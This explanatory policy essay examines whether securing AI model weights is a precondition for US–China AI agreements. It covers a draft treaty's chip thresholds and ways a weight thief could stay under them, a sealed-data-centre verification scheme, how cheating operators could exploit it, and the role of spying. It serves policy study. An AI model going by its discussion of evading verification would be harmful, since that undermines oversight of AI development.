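Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one, so nobody could train anything very advanced on a cluster small enough to go undeclared.

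None of the articles deals with stolen weights. Security appears in a separate list of steps governments could take now, with the stated aim of preventing "proliferation to and misuse by third parties including terrorists or rogue states". This frames security as nonproliferation, as one might expect in a plan that China would have to sign.

### What a leak would defeat

Sixteen H100s would need 200 years to train a model that takes 10²⁶ operations, but someone who steals the model has it as soon as the copying ends. Inspectors can then no longer tell who has which capabilities by counting chips and training runs.

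The limit on clusters helps a little, because the thief still has to run the model. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 16 of them hold 1.28 terabytes. A five-terabyte model needs more than 60 H100s, which is too many to keep legally outside a declared facility.

A thief could get around this by compressing the weights to a quarter of their size, which would just about fit them onto 16 chips. The thief could also choose a different chip. The draft measures clusters by speed, which matters most in training, but running a model depends heavily on memory. Nvidia's H20, designed to comply with American limits on exports to China, has about 15% of the H100's speed but slightly more memory. A thief could own 107 H20s without exceeding the draft's limit, and together they would hold about ten terabytes.

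A cluster like that might be enough for a small group looking for software flaws or working on a pathogen. It could not run nearly enough copies for a country that wanted to automate its AI research. The chip rules would therefore still limit the scale of what a thief could do, and several other provisions would survive in part:

| Provision in the draft | After a leak |
|---|---|
| Ban on large training runs | Still stops the thief from training a more advanced model |
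| Monitoring of chip production and sales | Still works |
| Limit on further training of existing models | Hard to enforce, since 16 hidden H100s could reach it in about 73 days |
| Official tests of newly trained models | Say nothing about how a thief has altered a copy |
| Right to sabotage or attack a violator's data centres | Can destroy chips but cannot recover every copy |

The damage from a leak also depends on when the agreement starts, and an early agreement could survive a leak that would end a later one. Scher and colleagues want AI development to stop before anyone trains a model that is dangerous merely to run. If such a model already exists, they say, governments will have to control the use of AI as well as its training, which means more intrusive inspections.

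An agreement may already be too late to prevent some capabilities from being developed. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, describes Anthropic's Claude Mythos as a significant jump in frontier models' hacking ability, and says its development prompted the American government to restrict its deployment. A treaty that stopped all training tomorrow would still have to deal with the weights of models like Mythos.

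### Letting inspectors in without letting weights out

Weight security also matters to an agreement because inspectors need access to data centres, and no government will grant it if the inspectors could leave with its best models.

The draft raises concerns about weight security. Developers would have to show the coalition's technical staff all the code and data for a monitored training run, and hand over copies of the model on request. Inspectors could not take storage devices out of the building, but another article requires the technical body to pass all the information it receives, unfiltered, to both Washington and Beijing. If a copy of a model counts as information, each country would receive the other's weights. This is evidently unintended, since the draft elsewhere rules out giving countries access to models they did not train. Negotiators could fix the wording, but the technical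 body would still hold copies of many countries' models, which thieves could try to steal.

Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 study led from Oxford, look for a way to check what chips are doing without seeing the data. In MIRI's *Summary* of its own research on verification, published in March 2026, the institute suggests keeping logs of what chips do and re-running a fraction of the work on hardware that both sides trust. Put together, the two proposals would work roughly like this:

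1. Engineers from both countries inspect the operator's data centre and install monitoring, so that each side knows which chips are there and how they are connected.
2. As the chips work, the system converts each record of code, data and weights into a short string called a cryptographic commitment. The string does not reveal the record, but if anyone later changes the record, the two will no longer match. The verifier gets the strings and the operator keeps the records.
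3. The verifier picks some of the strings at random. By this time it is too late for the operator to alter the records behind them.
4. The operator sends those records, encrypted, to a sealed data centre that the two countries have built together and guard together. Neither can read what is inside.
5. Computers in the sealed centre check that the records match the strings, repeat the work, compare the results and test whether the work broke any rule.
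6. The verifier receives the answer and nothing else, and the centre erases the records.

The verifier does not need many samples. If a fraction f of the records is false, the chance that n random samples include at least one false record is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. With 1% of the records false, 300 samples will include a false one about 95% of the time, whether the data centre has produced ten thousand records or ten billion. If a cheat confines the illegal work to 0.1% of the records, the verifier needs about 3,000 samples for the same confidence.

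The small size of the answers protects the weights. If the sealed centre sends out a single yes or no for each sample, 300 samples release 300 bits, while a five-terabyte model contains 40 trillion. Even a verifier that had secretly rigged the test to leak the model through its answers would get almost none of it.

However, the design checks only work that the operator has recorded, so the verifier must also make sure that the records account for everything the chips did and that there are no other chips elsewhere. The same calculation can also give slightly different results on different hardware, so the verifier has to tolerate small discrepancies, which a cheating operator could try to use to hide violations.

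The sealed centre is the biggest worry. Repeating a step of training requires the model's weights at that step, so a laboratory could pass an inspection only by sending its weights out of the building, which its security is meant to prevent. The centre would then hold some of both countries' most valuable files. Harack and colleagues say their scheme depends partly on cutting-edge security, and refer readers to the RAND report that defined the five security levels. A centre that both the United States and China could trust would presumably need SL5, since each would have to assume that the other's intelligence services would try to get in.

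### How much of this is ready

Harack and colleagues conclude that states could not verify rules about data centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. Their assumptions are deliberately pessimistic, including rapid progress in algorithms and training spread over many small sites. They think existing verification methods are good enough for agreements to share knowledge about AI risks or pool resources for a joint project, although a government that shares knowledge must accept some risk of misuse. They are much less hopeful about verifying agreements on AI in weapons.

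Some of the hardware for the sealed environment already exists. Leading AI chips offer "confidential computing", which lets two parties run a calculation on private data and see only the result. But MIRI warns that current chips may not withstand an attack by a well-resourced state. Adding better protection to the chips would take years, and the owner of a finished chip cannot prove that it contains no hidden functions, because examining its whole structure would destroy it. Harack and colleagues are more optimistic about separate devices attached to a data centre's network, which engineers might be able to design and install within months, but they concede that the cost and difficulty at scale are unknown.

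IFP considers none of these technologies mature and reports that, even on optimistic counts, barely 50 people worldwide work on them. This fits the Oxford forecast, which assumes five years of effort that governments have not yet begun.

Physical inspection is the exception. According to MIRI, inspectors could start counting chips, checking them for tampering and installing cameras almost immediately. As a crude fallback, the draft agreement says that if inspectors cannot tell what some chips are doing, the owner must switch them off. Checking that a machine is off exposes no weights. But switching chips off also stops any useful work they were doing, so IFP fears that without better verification, slowing AI down could come to mean halting it.

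### Whether "precondition" is the right word

Agreements differ greatly in what a theft would do to them:

| Agreement | Effect of a theft | Does it need strong weight security? |
|---|---|---|
| Incident hotline | None, though the theft might be a reason to call | No |
| Shared testing methods | Little, because the partners exchange methods and not models | No |
| Advance notice of large training runs | Little, because the notices need not include weights | No |
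| Low ceiling on new training | The thief gets an older model from above the ceiling | Yes, for those older models |
| Pause by the leading developers | A rival or an outsider catches up while they stand still | Yes |
| Rules on how people may use a model | Copies appear that nobody monitors | Yes |

The claim that no agreement on AI could last without secure weights is therefore too strong. In September 2026, Washington and Beijing agreed to set up an incident channel while, according to IFP, well-resourced state hackers could still steal the weights of American models. But the claim is about right for pauses and capability limits, the agreements that most people who make it have in mind. MIRI says some policies may require monitoring every copy of a deployed model, and that this might be possible if developers can keep the weights safe in a few data centres.

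Weights have to be secure by the time a limit takes effect. Calling security a "precondition" also wrongly suggests that it must come before negotiation. The two governments could agree on a limit first and give their laboratories a deadline to reach SL4 or SL5, much as the draft gives countries 120 days to move their chips into declared facilities. The agreement would then give companies a reason to spend money on some of the security it needs.

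Theft between the parties matters most when one is well ahead. If the best American and Chinese models were equally capable, neither country would gain much by stealing the other's, and both would mainly fear thieves from elsewhere. At present the United States is ahead, so a pause would require stronger security from the United States than from China, at least against theft by each other.

Keeping dangerous models from outside thieves requires both countries to secure them. Suppose each country has a 30% chance of having a dangerous model stolen in a given year, and that the two risks are independent. The chance of at least one theft is 51%. If American laboratories cut their risk to 1% and the Chinese risk stays at 30%, the chance is still about 31%. An American official who asked Beijing to improve its security for this reason would find it awkward to also say that the purpose of securing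 weights is to beat China.

### Openly released weights

Publishing a model's weights gives everyone the access that a thief would gain by stealing them. If Chinese companies keep publishing the weights of strong models, one might think that protecting American weights achieves very little.

The objection is partly right. IFP estimates that Chinese and openly released models trail the frontier by around eight months, and it expected Chinese organisations to have a model as capable as Claude Mythos by the end of 2026. On those figures, keeping a particular model secret delays general access to a comparable one by less than a year, so weight security protects only the best closed model's lead over the best open one.

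But eight months is the delay when everyone keeps training new models. Under a ceiling on training, developers would have no new, more capable models to publish, so open models would catch up with closed ones more slowly. Protecting the most capable existing weights could then be useful for many years. The objection is therefore weaker once an agreement is in force.

Scher and colleagues concede that nobody can stop people from using models that are already public. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained above their draft's ceiling, and many of them had been openly released. They hope only to prevent large modifications to these models. They also suggest that Washington work with Beijing on standards for open models that could help someone make biological or other weapons of mass destruction. An agreement that relied on secure weights would need similar standards for every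 dangerous capability, or a company could legally give away a capability its rival had spent hundreds of millions of dollars protecting.

### A secure lead instead of an agreement

Some supporters of the race case might reply that a secure lead, which they already want for the extra time it provides, would make inspectors, sealed data centres and trust in Beijing unnecessary. Weight security would then replace an agreement instead of making one possible.

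This approach is attractive because there is no verification yet that could fail, and because a government can improve its own laboratories' security without anyone else's agreement. IFP thinks that tighter controls on chips and distillation might, in the best case, extend the American lead to more than two years.

But an American lead would be temporary. IFP itself points out that the computing power needed to train a model of a given capability may be falling at least tenfold a year. At that rate, even with a hundredfold disadvantage in computing power, China could train a model as capable as America's current best in about two years. Scher and colleagues use a slower rate of threefold a year, which gives a little over four years. Weight security does not change these estimates, because they assume that China trains its own model. A secure lead could postpone the need for an agreement,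 which might be very valuable if the dangerous years fall within that delay, but other countries will eventually have to agree to hold back too.

In the meantime, a rival that could neither steal the leading model nor bargain over it might be tempted by sabotage, as the mutual-sabotage argument predicts.

### What spies contribute

Better security might also make an agreement harder to verify. Spies already do some of the verifying, and a government that can no longer spy on its rival's labs may assume the worst. On this view, the safest arrangement might even be for the major powers all to have access to each other's models.

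Alternatively, each country could let the other use its best model through a controlled service that does not expose the weights. But it would be hard for a country to prove that the model it offers is its best and that it has not made the model perform badly on purpose. Proving this would take much of the same machinery as the inspection design.

But a spy who copies the weights gets the model itself as well as knowledge about it, which leaves the leader less time for safety. Suppose an American laboratory could build a dangerous successor to its present model in eight months, and China would need at least 18 months on its own but only six with a stolen copy. Without the theft, the laboratory can spend ten extra months on safety or negotiation and still finish no later than China. If the weights are stolen, China could finish two months earlier than the laboratory even if the laboratory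 spends no extra time. The theft would leave the Chinese government better informed, but it would also put both countries in more of a hurry.

Security can to some extent stop a rival from stealing a model's weights while still letting it learn what the model can do. A memo describing the model's capabilities might take up 50 kilobytes, one hundred-millionth of the size of a five-terabyte model. A limit on outgoing data that makes the weights very hard to steal will therefore hardly slow down the theft of the memo. Vetting staff and restricting who knows what would hinder both kinds of theft, so a government that wanted its rival to stay reasonably well informed would rely more on data limits and less on secrecy.

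The draft agreement would let each country use satellites, intercepted signals and hacking to check on the others, and would forbid deliberate concealment. These methods would be needed because a surprise inspection requires the consent of every member of the governing council, initially the United States and China. Either could therefore veto an inspection of its own sites, and the other would have to rely on intelligence. The draft does not explain how a laboratory could keep Chinese hackers away from its weights without interfering with the hacking that the agreement permits. Negotiators would need to specify which systems hackers may enter, or remove hacking from the permitted methods.

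Harack and colleagues think spying is useful mainly for catching false declarations, such as a data centre that a government failed to list. They doubt that it could give reliable, continuous access to the details of a rival's computing, so losing some intelligence from spying would matter less if inspectors could provide that access. Until inspectors can, secrecy on both sides is a problem. IFP wants American agencies to spy on Chinese laboratories, partly to confirm that China is keeping an agreement. It also wants them to help American companies detect and mislead foreign spies. If Beijing did the same, each government would know less about the other just when it had more reason to worry.

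### Preparing to verify

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They were worried about AI systems taking over AI research and, as IFP quotes the letter, asked the American government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter did not say what pacing would involve, and IFP complains that it gave no specific justification for its claims.

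Under IFP's proposed definition, governments and companies would agree in advance on thresholds for which kinds of automated research are too dangerous. A company that crossed one would have incentives to move chips and staff to safety research or to serving customers. Because the chips would keep running, this would be much less costly than a pause.

A ban on using existing models for certain research would also be much harder to verify than a ban on training new ones, according to Scher and colleagues. It would depend heavily on weight security too, because a stolen model that can do AI research can do it anywhere with enough chips. IFP expects foreign governments to make stealing such a model a priority.

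Most of its proposals on verification are preparatory. A consortium of government and industry would pay for research, provide test clusters and build a pilot data centre whose work outsiders could check. Intelligence agencies would try to defeat the checks. In one contest, teams would sign mock agreements on chip use, then win prizes for cheating undetected or for proving that another team had cheated. American officials would use the new dialogue with China to discuss which verification technologies each side might accept.

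Weight security comes in a different part of the report, among measures to extend the American lead. IFP wants the government to set guidelines for reaching SL4 or SL5 and to build a small data centre to that standard. RAND estimates that a first version would cost $37–50 million. Building it would also teach engineers much of what they would need to know to build a sealed inspection centre, and IFP adapted its diagram of the facility from a design for verifying and evaluating AI. Congress could fund the data centre to stay ahead of China or to make an agreement with China possible. But Chinese engineers would have to help build the inspection centre, and they would be more likely to take part if Washington had justified the data centre as a step towards an agreement.

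There may be little time for any of this. Five years of serious effort, starting when the Oxford study was published, would end in 2030, but OpenAI hopes to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. If it succeeds, governments that want an agreement that year will probably have to rely on counting chips, switching some of them off, and spying.
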